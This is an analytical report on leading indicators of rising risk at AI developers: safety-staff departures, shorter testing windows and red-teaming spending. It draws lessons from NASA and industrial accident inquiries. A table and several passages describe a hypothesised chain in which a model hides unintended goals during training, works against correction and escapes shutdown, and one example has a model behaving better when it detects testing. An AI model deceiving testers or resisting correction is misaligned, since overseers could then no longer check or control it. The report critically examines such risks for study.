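# Leading Indicators of Rising Risk at AI Developers: Safety Departures, Testing Time and Red-Teaming Budgets

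## What a leading indicator of an AI risk stage is

OpenAI gave testers six months to check GPT-4 for dangers, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. By April 2025, testers of its newest models were getting days, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), which summarizes a Financial Times report based on accounts from eight people familiar with the matter. What, if anything, does a change like that predict?

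Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each employs a safety team, whose main job is to study, test for or reduce dangers from those models. Outsiders see little of this work, but they may hear about it when a researcher resigns and explains why, or when a tester complains to a reporter. Some writers on AI risk treat such events as early warning that competition is weakening a developer's precautions and that something worse will follow. These events can also have more ordinary explanations. People change jobs often when employers are competing for staff, and a test that once took a month may now take an afternoon.

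Both readings fit the OpenAI case. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved in testing o3 found the process less thorough and short of resources. They attributed the rush to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Their account supports the alarming reading, but "six months" and "days" measure only time, not how many testers there were, which tests they ran, or how much of the work had been automated since 2023.

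### Leading and lagging indicators in industry

The vocabulary for this problem comes from chemical plants and refineries. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) is a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), for sites where a failure could cause a major accident. A lagging indicator is a measure, such as a count of incidents, that changes only after harm or failure has occurred. HSE's definition includes near misses in which an important control failed. A leading indicator is a measurable sign that changes before the failure it is used to predict. HSE defines it more practically, as a routine check that staff are carrying out the actions on which a safety control depends.

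The guide uses the example of a storage business with 160 tanks of liquids such as hexane and sulphuric acid. For inspection and maintenance, the lagging indicator is the number of unexpected leaks from failed hoses, valves, pipes, tanks or similar parts. One leading indicator is the percentage of maintenance actions that staff finish on time. If repairs fall behind in March, the leading indicator changes that month, while the lagging indicator doesn't change until a hose bursts, which might happen in August or never.

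Engineers disagree about how much a leading indicator can predict. The Baker panel, which reviewed BP's American refineries after the 2005 explosion at Texas City, wrote of "leading, predictive measures" and concluded that BP's reliance on lagging ones had impaired its ability to detect deterioration. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, says that leading metrics give managers a chance to act but are "not predictive of the future". A manager with a growing list of overdue repairs knows that a defence is weakening, but not whether or when the tank will leak. IChemE's more cautious view is the better one to apply to AI developers, at least until somebody has compared the signals with what happened afterwards.

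Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, quotes the Baker panel's passage to criticize it. Hopkins argues that the panel sometimes confused the distinction between early and late measures with the distinction between measures of personal safety and process safety. A refinery's rate of lost-time injuries is a poor guide to whether an explosion is coming, however promptly the company reports it. An AI company can make the same mistake if it relies on its count of offensive chatbot answers, which may fall for a year while the risk that a model resists correction rises.

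The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), a standard for refineries and petrochemical plants, sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover larger and smaller releases of material and have standard definitions. Tiers 3 and 4 are closer to leading indicators, extending to measures of operating discipline, and each company defines its own. API considers the first two tiers suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends the other two for internal use at individual plants. Anyone who tracks leading indicators at AI developers using only public data is therefore trying to do from outside what refineries do internally.

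That limits which indicators are available, and the available ones are not the best. In the storage example, HSE considered a common leading indicator, progress with the inspection schedule, but chose instead the percentage of critical equipment that works to specification when inspected, because that is much closer to the outcome. The testing window, the time between testers' first access to a near-final model and its release, resembles the indicator HSE dropped, because it counts the days on which people could have looked for faults. The faults they found, and whether anyone fixed them, would be a closer measure, but outsiders seldom have that information.

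Departures from a safety team are even further removed. HSE warns against leading indicators that are too far from the control that matters, such as a company recording how many staff finished induction training when it needs to know whether they can run a particular process. A resignation changes who works at the developer, but several more steps must follow before it changes what a model does. HSE recommends comparing the two kinds of indicator. If the leading ones look bad while the lagging one stays good, the company is probably measuring the wrong thing. A plant with regular small leaks can make that comparison, but a good lagging indicator is weak evidence when the failure has happened only once or never.

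### The chain on the Longterm Wiki

A risk cascade is a chain of stages in which each failure makes the next more likely. One stage might be competition leading a developer to cut safety work. *AI Risk Cascade Pathways Model*, a page last edited in December 2025 on Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, describes five cascades. One concerns the decay of human judgement, another the concentration of economic power, and two are combinations. A developer's safety work matters most in the fifth, the "technical failure cascade". The table lists its stages and the rate the page gives for each, interpreted here as the chance that one stage leads to the next.

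| Stage | What happens | Rate on the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Racing to corner-cutting | Rivalry shortens schedules, and developers test less | 80–90% |
| Corner-cutting to unintended goals ("mesa-optimization") | Training produces a model that pursues a goal nobody chose, and thin testing misses it | 40–60% |
| Unintended goals to deception ("deceptive alignment") | The model behaves well during training in a way that hides the goal | 30–50% |
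| Deception to "scheming" | The model works against attempts to correct it | 60–80% |
| Scheming to "corrigibility failure" | People can no longer shut the model down or modify it | 50–70% |
| Corrigibility failure to catastrophe | Loss of control causes severe harm | 30–60% |

Only the first link is about companies. The others are about what happens inside a model and between a model and the people running it, so they need different evidence. Even if a wave of resignations proved that a developer was cutting corners, it would not establish whether cutting corners produces a deceptive model.

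The wiki gives this cascade a 2–8% chance of running to the end, over 5 to 15 years. That is roughly consistent with the six rates behind it, since multiplying the low ones gives about 0.9% and multiplying the high ones gives about 9%. But the rates themselves are poorly sourced. The page has no footnotes and describes their basis as "expert elicitation, historical rates" without naming an expert. Its to-do list still includes finishing the sections on quantitative analysis and limitations. It also uses the figure 80–90% for three different quantities that are unlikely to be equal: the chance that racing sets off the chain, the share of cascades that pass through corner-cutting, and the share that an international treaty would block.

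The wiki's early-warning table proposes safety team departures and timeline compression as leading indicators of "racing escalation". The suggested data sources are job boards and reports from the developers. The warning time is two years or more, and the alert threshold is three or more indicators in six months. At the next level, with six months to two years of warning, the wiki lists documented corner-cutting and unexplained behaviour in tests. The row for racing escalation omits red-teaming spending, which belongs there by the wiki's own logic, because the first link the wiki describes is that economic pressure reduces safety investment.

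The row is an imprecise forecast. It names two indicators but requires three, so an observer must either count single events, such as three resignations, or add other kinds of indicator. It is also unclear whether the two years lead up to corner-cutting, the first deceptive model or the catastrophe. On the wiki's schedule, the shortened testing of April 2025 would point to trouble in April 2027 or later, but an observer could not say in advance which trouble would confirm the forecast. HSE's equivalent of the alert threshold is a "tolerance", the point at which a drift in a leading indicator is reported to senior management. HSE wants the management team to set the tolerance so that somebody with the power to intervene has agreed beforehand to pay attention, whereas no developer has agreed to the wiki's threshold.

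### Two numbers that do not hold up

The wiki supports the first link with an apparent measurement, that pressure to deploy reduces safety testing time by 40–60%, and credits it to Anthropic's research on constitutional AI. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) contains no such finding. It describes a way to train a chatbot to be harmless using a short list of written principles, with a second model judging its answers in place of human labels for harm. It does not study deadlines or measure how long anyone spent on testing. The wiki's list of sources also credits the paper with showing that time pressure increases alignment failures, which it does not show.

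A range of 40–60 appears only once in the paper, in a passage on training. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing the less harmful of two answers, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40 and 60 percent, because without the limit the trained chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. The wiki's number may have come from this passage, but this is a guess.

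The paper by Bai and colleagues shows why a cut in testing could reflect either neglect or automation. They warn that their method, by reducing the need for human feedback, makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed. They also count it as a benefit that developers may no longer need many people to trick models into harmful answers. Their own work had already replaced some of this human effort. Of the 182,831 prompts they used to provoke bad behaviour in the first phase of training, people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest, about three quarters. These prompts were for training, so they don't measure pre-release checks. Still, an outsider who saw only that such a company was spending less on human testers could not tell whether it was neglecting testing or automating it.

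The wiki also reports that deceptive alignment emerges in 15% of models trained under time pressure, against 3% under normal conditions. It credits Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but cites only "Apollo Research findings" and, in its list of sources, "Research papers", with no title, author or date. Until someone identifies the study, the figures are unsupported. The study would also have been unusual and expensive, because somebody would have had to train many models, with and without time pressure, and then test them all. Apollo is known for testing models that other companies trained. Even if the experiment was done, with twenty models in each group, rates of 15% and 3% would mean three deceptive models against fewer than one, a gap that chance could easily produce.

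The wiki is therefore the source of a proposal about which signals to watch, but it is not evidence that watching them works. Its rates and its two-year lead should not be used in any calculation. The proposal may still be right, and researchers can test it by measuring the signals and comparing them with events.

### Signals about the organisation and signals about the model

The wiki recommends monitoring four things for the technical cascade: anomalies in automated tests, retention of safety staff, scores for how well researchers can interpret a model's inner workings, and the compression of deployment timelines. This list mixes facts about a model (test anomalies and interpretability scores) with facts about an organisation (staff retention and timelines). The indicators in this report (departures, testing windows and spending on red teaming) are all organisational, and mixing them with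 test scores causes confusion.

Organisational signals are useful partly because they help an observer judge how far to trust a model's test results. A signal about a model exists only if somebody tests the model properly. Suppose a developer halves its testing window and the testers then report fewer dangerous behaviours. The model may be safer, or the testers may have run out of time before they reached the hard cases. An observer who knew about the shorter window would trust the improved results less. This use of organisational signals does not depend on the rest of the cascade being true.

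However, as HSE would point out, organisational signals are far removed from the hazard. A resignation letter is evidence about a workplace, so it bears on the hazard less directly than a dangerous result from a well-run test. Where the two kinds of evidence conflict, and the tests were thorough and open to outsiders, the test results should usually take precedence.

### Where the evidence comes from

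Most public information about safety work at frontier developers concerns red teaming, system cards and safety frameworks. In red teaming, staff or outsiders try to make a model fail or cause harm so that developers can find and fix its faults. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

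System cards and safety frameworks come from the developer, which has an interest in how they read. Resignation statements and leaks come from people with interests of their own. A simple scale of five evidence grades helps to keep these apart:

1. Audited or legally required disclosure. An example would be the research spending in a listed company's audited accounts.
2. Company document. The count of 42,496 human-written prompts in the paper by Bai and colleagues belongs here: Anthropic's staff produced it, and no outsider audited it.
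3. Named first-hand account. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, left the company in 2024 and said that its safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to products, as Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* recounts.
4. Anonymous account in the press. The Financial Times report of testers getting days is of this grade.
5. Outside inference. An observer who estimates the size of a safety team from job boards, as the wiki suggests, has evidence of this grade.

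The order roughly follows how much someone risks by making a false statement. A company that misstates its audited accounts can end up in court, and Leike staked his professional reputation on his criticism. An anonymous tester risks less by exaggerating. However, a good newspaper will have checked the story with others, and an employee risks their job by talking to the press at all.

A document with a high grade may not answer the question. Audited accounts, for example, rarely list spending on red teaming, while an anonymous tester knows exactly how many days the company allowed for testing. Much of the evidence that would settle whether a developer is cutting corners is grade 3 or 4, and an observer who discarded everything below grade 2 would be left with the developer's own description of itself. It is sensible to keep the weaker evidence and label it. The wiki's 40–60% gets no grade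 because there is no sign that anyone ever observed it.

The grade depends on who first made the observation, and repetition does not raise it. A single search finds at least four other outlets repeating the Financial Times story, and together they count as one report at grade 4. The retellings also differ. City AM reports that OpenAI gives evaluators days to test new language models in general, while The Decoder applies the figure only to o3. Anyone trying to establish a trend needs to know whether the short testing time was a policy or a single rushed release.

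## Why a signal might precede a failure

Suppose a developer halves its testing window in the spring and its new model causes serious harm in the autumn. The shorter window may have contributed to the harm, but the two events could be connected in other ways, and each possible connection calls for a different response.

### Cause, symptom or fellow effect

In the simplest case, the signal is a cause of the failure. Five people who test a model for a week will miss faults that twenty people would find in a month. If short testing windows precede failures for this reason, giving testers more time lowers the risk, whether or not the developer discloses the change.

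A signal can also be a symptom of a fault that already exists. A researcher might discover that a model behaves better when it detects a test, warn the managers, and resign when they release it anyway. The resignation precedes the failure only because the researcher knew about the fault before the public did. If the developer pays such people a bonus to stay, or has them sign agreements not to criticize it, it removes the signal without fixing the fault. Outsiders are then worse off, because a year without resignations looks to them like a sign that things are going well.

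A signal may also precede a failure because production pressure, the push of deadlines, rivals and revenue against slower or safer work, causes both. A manager racing a rival might cancel a round of red teaming and, in the same week, approve a feature that gives the model access to customers' files. If the feature leads to a disaster that the red team would never have looked for, the cancelled round predicted the disaster without causing it. Restoring the round would achieve little while the pressure remained. An observer also learns less from a signal of this kind than from one that helps cause the failure. Someone who already knows how strong the pressure is learns almost nothing more from the cancelled round, unless the cancellation itself let faults through.

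One event can fit all of these descriptions. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he described a symptom by saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. The company also lost its head of alignment, which could cause later faults, and competition may have driven both the resignation and whatever else OpenAI was rushing. Leike's statement is good evidence for the symptom but poor evidence of how much safety work stopped after he left.

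### Whether pressure cuts safety work

The argument for watching these signals has three premises: pressure leads organizations to cut safety work, less safety work lets more faults through, and some of those faults lead to serious failure. The best records for the first premise come from NASA. After the agency lost the space shuttles Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, investigators read its internal schedules and questioned its staff.

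The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes budget and schedule pressure at NASA. Over a decade the Shuttle programme's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power, and NASA shrank the workforce and handed some duties, including safety oversight, to contractors. In 2001 planners trying to save money set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. The date was realistic when managers approved it, but late deliveries and technical problems used up the spare time. By December 2002 a chart shown to NASA's administrator gave the station programme zero days of margin. Managers had been recovering time by reducing some testing at Kennedy Space Center and running more tasks in parallel, and they planned to add a third shift of workers. Headquarters also sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch.

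When investigators asked whether this amounted to pressure, several senior managers firmly said no. But staff in both the Shuttle and station programmes described considerable pressure, and some worried about safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the evidence, on balance, supported the staff. An official NASA denial would have been graded 2 on the evidence scale and the staff's complaints 3 or 4, so a reader who relied strictly on the grades would have wrongly believed the managers.

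The Challenger record is more mixed. NASA's drive to reach 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that the safety, reliability and quality assurance workforce at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster rockets, was shrinking as the flight rate rose. At headquarters, the chief engineer, who was responsible for these functions across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25 percent of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another spent 10 percent.

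By NASA's own figures, the number of quality assurance staff fell by 70 percent between 1970 and 1985. But the whole agency was shrinking, and the House Committee on Science and Technology said only that a disproportionate share of the cuts "may have occurred" among safety staff at Marshall and headquarters. It is also unclear whether pressure explains the cuts. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA declared the Shuttle operational after its test flights and apparently believed that routine flying would need less safety work. The commission called this reasoning faulty because the Shuttle was still a new system with almost no history, but managers could have made that mistake without any deadline pressure.

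NASA also had an efficiency argument for cutting inspections. Eight days after the Challenger explosion, the Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted an inspector named Huddleston, the only one left of five senior NASA inspectors who had audited contractors' work. A NASA spokesman replied that the agency had sharply reduced its inspections because it now had a prime contractor. The newspaper added that there was no evidence that the cuts had caused the explosion. Readers in 1986, like readers of the 2025 story about OpenAI's testers, thus had difficulty finding out whether somebody or something else was now doing the work.

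For AI developers, the evidence for the first premise comes mainly from accounts like those of OpenAI's testers, who blamed competition for their shorter schedule. Their claim is plausible, and they were in a position to know. But pressure can also lead a company to test more. One that sells to banks and hospitals may spend more on testing when it has more to lose from a scandal, so an observer has to check what a developer cut rather than infer it from the state of the market.

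### Whether less safety work lets faults through

Challenger broke apart because hot gas leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a booster rocket joint. The Rogers Commission found that the warning had been in NASA's records for two years. Over the first nine Shuttle flights, inspectors found one O-ring problem in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half of the missions had one. Nobody analysed the trend, although Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the commission that his people had the data and only needed to put it together.

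On this account, the staff cuts were at least partly a cause, since spotting such trends was the safety staff's job. The commission thought a properly working safety organisation might have prevented the accident. However, it also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch, when engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in the cold. Doubling the safety staff would therefore have made no difference to that meeting.

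The House Committee on Science and Technology disagreed about the main cause, blaming years of poor technical decisions. In its view, information about the joint had reached every level of Shuttle management, including at a detailed briefing at headquarters in August 1985. Everyone at that briefing had a technical background, but nobody recommended grounding the fleet, and they agreed to keep flying while speeding up the repair. The committee also warned that a smaller technical staff does not automatically make managers worse at finding problems, because the harm comes from cuts in crucial areas. If the committee was right, more inspectors would mostly have produced more reports of a danger that managers had already accepted, and the shrinking safety staff was closer to another effect of the same underlying cause than to a cause of the accident.

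NASA's next steps give some support to the committee. It set up a headquarters office for safety, reliability and quality assurance, but the office lacked the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, schedule pressure and a "silent safety program" had both returned by the time of the Columbia accident. NASA had fixed one visible sign of trouble but left much of the underlying arrangement in place. This is one case, and the programme's budget was also falling, so it does not prove that new safety offices achieve nothing.

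Even where safety work does catch faults, the effect of a cut depends on how much work there was to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has ten serious faults and that each week of testing finds a fifth of those that remain. After *n* weeks, the expected number left is 10 × 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. Halving testing from 24 weeks to 12 raises that number by less than one, from about 0.05 to 0.7, while halving it from six weeks to three raises it by about 2.5, from 2.6 to 5.1.

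Automation can make up for a shorter testing window. If better tools let testers find 40% of the remaining faults each week, three weeks of testing leave 10 × 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.2 faults, slightly fewer than six weeks of the old method would leave. An outsider who saw only that the window had shrunk from six weeks to three would wrongly infer that more faults remained. However, the formula overstates what testing achieves because it treats all faults as equally hard to find. In practice, testers find the easy ones first, and a faster test that repeatedly runs the easy checks may never find the faults that matter most.

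### Whether those faults lead to serious failure

NASA officially classed the booster joint as a component whose failure could kill the crew. Engineers could also measure how close a flight had come to disaster. After one 1985 flight, they found that gas had eroded an O-ring in the rocket's nozzle joint to a depth of 0.171 inches, when they had expected 0.070 at most. No theory of organisations is needed to explain how an undetected fault led to seven deaths.

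The same step is the weakest when the argument is applied to AI. Most faults that testing misses lead to wrong answers, complaints and a correction a week later. A developer can fix a model after release, whereas nobody could replace an O-ring in flight. Supporting the premise properly would require evidence that serious failures came from faults that longer or better-staffed testing would probably have found, which the Longterm Wiki's rates don't provide.

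### Why people inside may not stop the decline

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why it may not be enough to rely on safety staff to notice and object when safety work declines. Normalization of deviance happens when people gradually come to see a breach of a safety norm as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. It can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from a study of the Challenger launch, and in her account the engineers and managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

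Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms. One is that production pressure reverses the burden of proof. NASA's engineers once had to show that a flight was safe before launch, but by 1986 the people urging caution had to show that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues claim that staff at AI developers who want to delay a release now have to win the argument against those who want to hurry.

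Prior success can also give false assurance. Each Shuttle that came home with damaged O-rings seemed to confirm that damaged O-rings were tolerable. Similarly, each model that a developer releases without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one. Overseers can make the same mistake. The House Committee on Science and Technology admitted that it had perhaps taken successful flights as a sign that everything behind them was sound.

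Structural secrecy occurs when the mere division of an organisation's work among departments and ranks keeps safety information from people who could act on it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, operators had dealt with small anomalies informally for years, so no one saw the pattern. The problem at NASA was more bureaucratic. In 1983 the agency reduced what Marshall had to report to the Shuttle programme's managers at Johnson Space Center. The Rogers Commission later reviewed Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 and found that none had gone to those managers. One copy had gone to an engineer in Johnson's flight control division.

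The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and the agency's managers overruled their own engineers. Barkett and colleagues see a close parallel in AI, where developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

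If the theory is right, departures would be most useful as a signal early in a decline, while staff were still arguing about it. People resign in protest over something that still strikes them as wrong. Once a shortened test has become normal, it no longer shocks anyone, and the safety team may be stable and content. A later period with few departures could therefore mean that the developer had fixed the problem or that everyone had got used to it.

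### Telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full record of a drift exists only after the disaster it led to, so nobody can produce one for an AI developer today. They accept that the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety frameworks are consistent with both normalization and an organisation learning under difficult conditions. They also note that AI developers discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, but doubt that awareness is sufficient protection.

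One proposed test could partly distinguish a developer that is learning from one whose norms are drifting. Researchers would collect successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and related documents, record whether each change made the rules stricter or looser, and compare the dates with outside events. If a developer is learning, changes should follow new safety information, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become stricter or better qualified. If its norms are drifting, changes should follow rivals' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let it relax its rules because a competitor has done so should become more entrenched.

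For example, suppose a developer drops a test in May. If an experiment in April had shown that the test measured the wrong thing, the developer appears to be learning from evidence. But if a rival had released a model in April without running any such test, the developer's standards appear to be slipping.

Both things may well have happened in April. Rivals release models and researchers publish safety findings so often that almost any revision will follow some of each, and a reader who already has an opinion will pick the event that supports it. The comparison would be fairer if one person judged the direction of each change without seeing its date, another listed the outside events, and both agreed in advance how many days counted as "following". They would then need to check whether revisions follow rivals' moves more often than randomly chosen dates do. Even a careful study might be inconclusive,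 because there are few frontier developers and each has published few versions. A clear result would still not settle whether a failure will follow, since an organisation can learn sincerely and still fail.

### Indicators that looked good before trouble

In the examples so far, something looked bad before the failure, but at other sites the indicators that managers or regulators had chosen looked fine.

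The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180, after a tower overflowed with flammable liquid. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the site's low rate of personal injuries had given a false picture of its process safety. BP had set a target of cutting budgets there by 25 percent in 1999, and another of 25 percent for 2005, while much of the equipment was in poor repair. Someone who watched spending and maintenance would have been worried even while the injury rate was low.

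In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The plant had come close to an accident, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's performance indicators for it, which track such things as unplanned shutdowns, had been green, the best rating. There was better evidence inside the plant, where rust and boric acid had been clogging the filters of the radiation monitors, but the staff responded by changing the filters more often.

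Departures from NASA were also a poor guide to risk. Figures that the agency gave the House Committee on Science and Technology show that departures fell by about 25 percent, from 1,983 in the 1981 fiscal year to 1,494 in 1985, the last full year before the Challenger disaster. About half of the people who left were officially retiring, and 17 percent said they were leaving for better pay. These agency-wide totals may conceal a worse trend among safety staff, but an outsider who had only the totals would have concluded that NASA was becoming a more settled place to work.

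AI developers can unintentionally give similar false reassurance. A safety team may keep all its members while managers move them from work on dangerous capabilities to customer complaints, and a testing window may stay at six weeks while the model's abilities double. Observers should therefore give good readings less weight than bad ones, at least until the indicator has a record of detecting real problems.

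### Disasters chosen in hindsight

Critics of this kind of evidence rightly point out that inquiries start with a failure and work backwards. In any large organisation, an inquiry will find overworked staff, ignored memos and a deadline, so such evidence shows how often a signal appears before failures, but not how often it appears when nothing goes wrong.

A signal's value as a warning depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears before failures divided by how often it appears when no failure follows. Suppose investigators find schedule pressure at nine out of ten organisations that failed and eight out of ten that did not. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, so an observer who learns of the pressure should barely change their estimate of the risk of failure.

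Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how drift operates, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to health care, and they take this as evidence that the process is general. It probably is, but that makes normalized deviance less useful as a warning sign. If nearly every hospital and railway has some, finding it at an AI developer does little to distinguish that developer from organisations that never have a disaster. The severity of the deviance might distinguish them, but somebody would first have to measure it.

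The Shuttle's history gives a rough idea of how often a warning based on budget cuts would be a false alarm. The Shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 87 flights between the return to flight in 1988 and Columbia's last. Two of 113 flights therefore ended in disaster, a base rate of about 1.8 percent. The 40 percent fall in the programme's purchasing power happened during those 87 safe flights. In February 1995 two review teams reported that NASA could make further cuts without harming safety, and for the next seven years, with no Shuttle lost, they appeared to be right. Anyone who predicted a disaster at each launch because the budget was shrinking would have been wrong dozens of times.

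But that record doesn't show that the cuts were harmless. If they had doubled the chance of losing a Shuttle from 1 percent per flight to 2 percent, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have fallen from about 42 percent to about 17 percent. Such a run was plausible at either level of risk, so it could not have shown whether the risk had doubled. Similarly, a few years of AI releases without catastrophe are compatible with a low risk and with a rising one.

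Some warnings were recorded before the failure, which helps answer part of the hindsight objection. In October 2002, insulating foam came off the Shuttle's fuel tank during a launch. The board responsible for such problems classified the loss as an "action" instead of the more serious "in-flight anomaly". It had never before given foam loss from that spot the lower classification. Managers at the next flight's readiness review accepted with little question that it was safe to fly. Less than four months after the foam loss, Columbia broke up during its return to Earth because foam from the same part of the tank had damaged its wing at launch.

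Investigators did not need hindsight to see that NASA had relaxed its classification of the hazard that destroyed the Shuttle. This change was a far more specific warning than the shrinking budget, but it came much later and appeared in internal paperwork, while the budget was public for years. Similarly, outside observers of AI developers can usually see broad signals such as departures early, but they learn about a downgraded test result from an inquiry after a failure, if at all.

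### Following firms and sites forward

The proper way to avoid hindsight bias is to choose a large group of organisations before anyone knows which will fail, record the signals and wait. Researchers can come close to this with old records if they withhold the outcomes until the method has produced its predictions.

Campbell and Shang (2022), in *Tone at the bottom*, did the second of these for corporate misconduct, using anonymous employee reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. The sample covered more than 4,000 public companies between 2008 and 2016, with a vocabulary of over 11,500 words, according to a blog post about the research, *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*. Campbell and Shang looked for words that were more common in reviews of companies that later broke the rules than in reviews of similar companies that did not. They turned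 the word counts into a risk index for each company and tested it on cases they had not used to build it.

The index improved predictions of misconduct even after controlling for a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage, past violations and overall Glassdoor rating. Campbell and Shang (2021) report in an earlier summary of the work that the index rose before misconduct came to light and fell during enforcement, when companies were probably fixing problems. It worked best for predicting misconduct further in the future, especially at companies with little history of it, and it also rose before whistleblower complaints by employees.

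This is the best evidence here that staff know about trouble early and that outsiders can learn some of what they know. It supports the symptom link, because a bad review does not cause fraud. *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (2017) describes related research that compared employees' ratings of public companies with the risk of misleading accounts. A correlation between the two does not by itself show which came first.

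The result may not carry over to AI. Campbell and Shang's summaries describe the improvement in prediction without giving its size, and with thousands of companies, a method can reliably beat chance and still be wrong about most of the firms it flags. They also counted only misconduct that authorities had discovered and penalized. In their leading example, the Wells Fargo scandal, employees opened two million fake accounts to meet sales targets and knew what they were doing. The staff of an AI developer may not know that a model has a dangerous fault. Their reviews or resignations could reveal that managers had cut a test, but not what the test would have found.

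Another obstacle is the small number of cases. Campbell and Shang could learn which words mattered from a large set of past violations. There are only a handful of frontier developers and few serious failures, so nobody can build an index for them in the same way. An observer has to rely on the general finding that informed staff complain early, and guess how strongly it applies.

Safety efforts can also change in response to failures, which makes them harder to read as early warnings. Lingard and colleagues (2017) tracked injuries and safety activities, such as briefings, over time on a large infrastructure construction project in Australia. Safety activities are supposed to reduce later injuries, but the study found that injuries also affected the activities. Managers stepped up some of them after injuries rose and let them slip when the figures improved. This was one project, and its results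 may not hold elsewhere, but something similar could happen at an AI company. A developer may double its spending on red teaming after a frightening incident, while another may cut its spending after a quiet year. An observer who compared only their spending would rate the first developer as safer, even though it spent more because of a failure that had already happened.

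## Counting departures from safety teams

Newspapers report resignations individually and favour those with quotable farewell statements. An indicator should instead measure the share of a defined group that left in a defined period and compare it with the usual rate. An observer has to make several decisions to calculate this rate, and any of them can change the result.

### Who counts, and out of how many

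In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing recklessly towards superintelligence. His announcement reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Although this was the most widely read safety resignation of the year, it may not belong in a count of departures from safety teams, because reducing dangers was not Coxon's main job. He had spent three years on research into how to train models, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

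David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, clearly qualifies. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is a borderline case. Its work included explaining the company's mission to staff and the public and checking that the company's operations matched it, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*.

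An observer should keep both a narrow count and a broad one, and write down both definitions before looking at who left. Otherwise the observer will include Coxon because his exit was dramatic and omit a colleague with the same job who left quietly. The observer should also fix the period in advance, because a count that starts with a famous resignation will look alarming from the beginning.

Interpreting a count of departures also requires the team's size, which developers seldom publish, and the number of people who joined. Suppose a safety team starts the year with 30 people, loses 8 and hires 12. It ends with 34, and its turnover is 8 divided by an average headcount of 32, or 25%. A newspaper could accurately report eight resignations without mentioning that the team grew. But if the whole company grew from 1,000 people to 2,000, the safety team's share of it fell from 3% to 1.7%, and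 each member may have more to check than before.

Departures get much more coverage than hires and replacements. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026, the company appointed Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams there, as interim head. Maxwell Zeff's Wired report is mainly about Heidecke's exit and mentions Jain's appointment well down in the article.

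A count of exits also misses people who stay at the company but stop working on safety. In 2025, a LinkedIn profile showed that Candela was now the "former" head of preparedness at OpenAI, the post responsible for catastrophic risks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* recounts that he had become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said he would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity". The observer should record this as a transfer, because the safety team lost a leader who stayed at the company.

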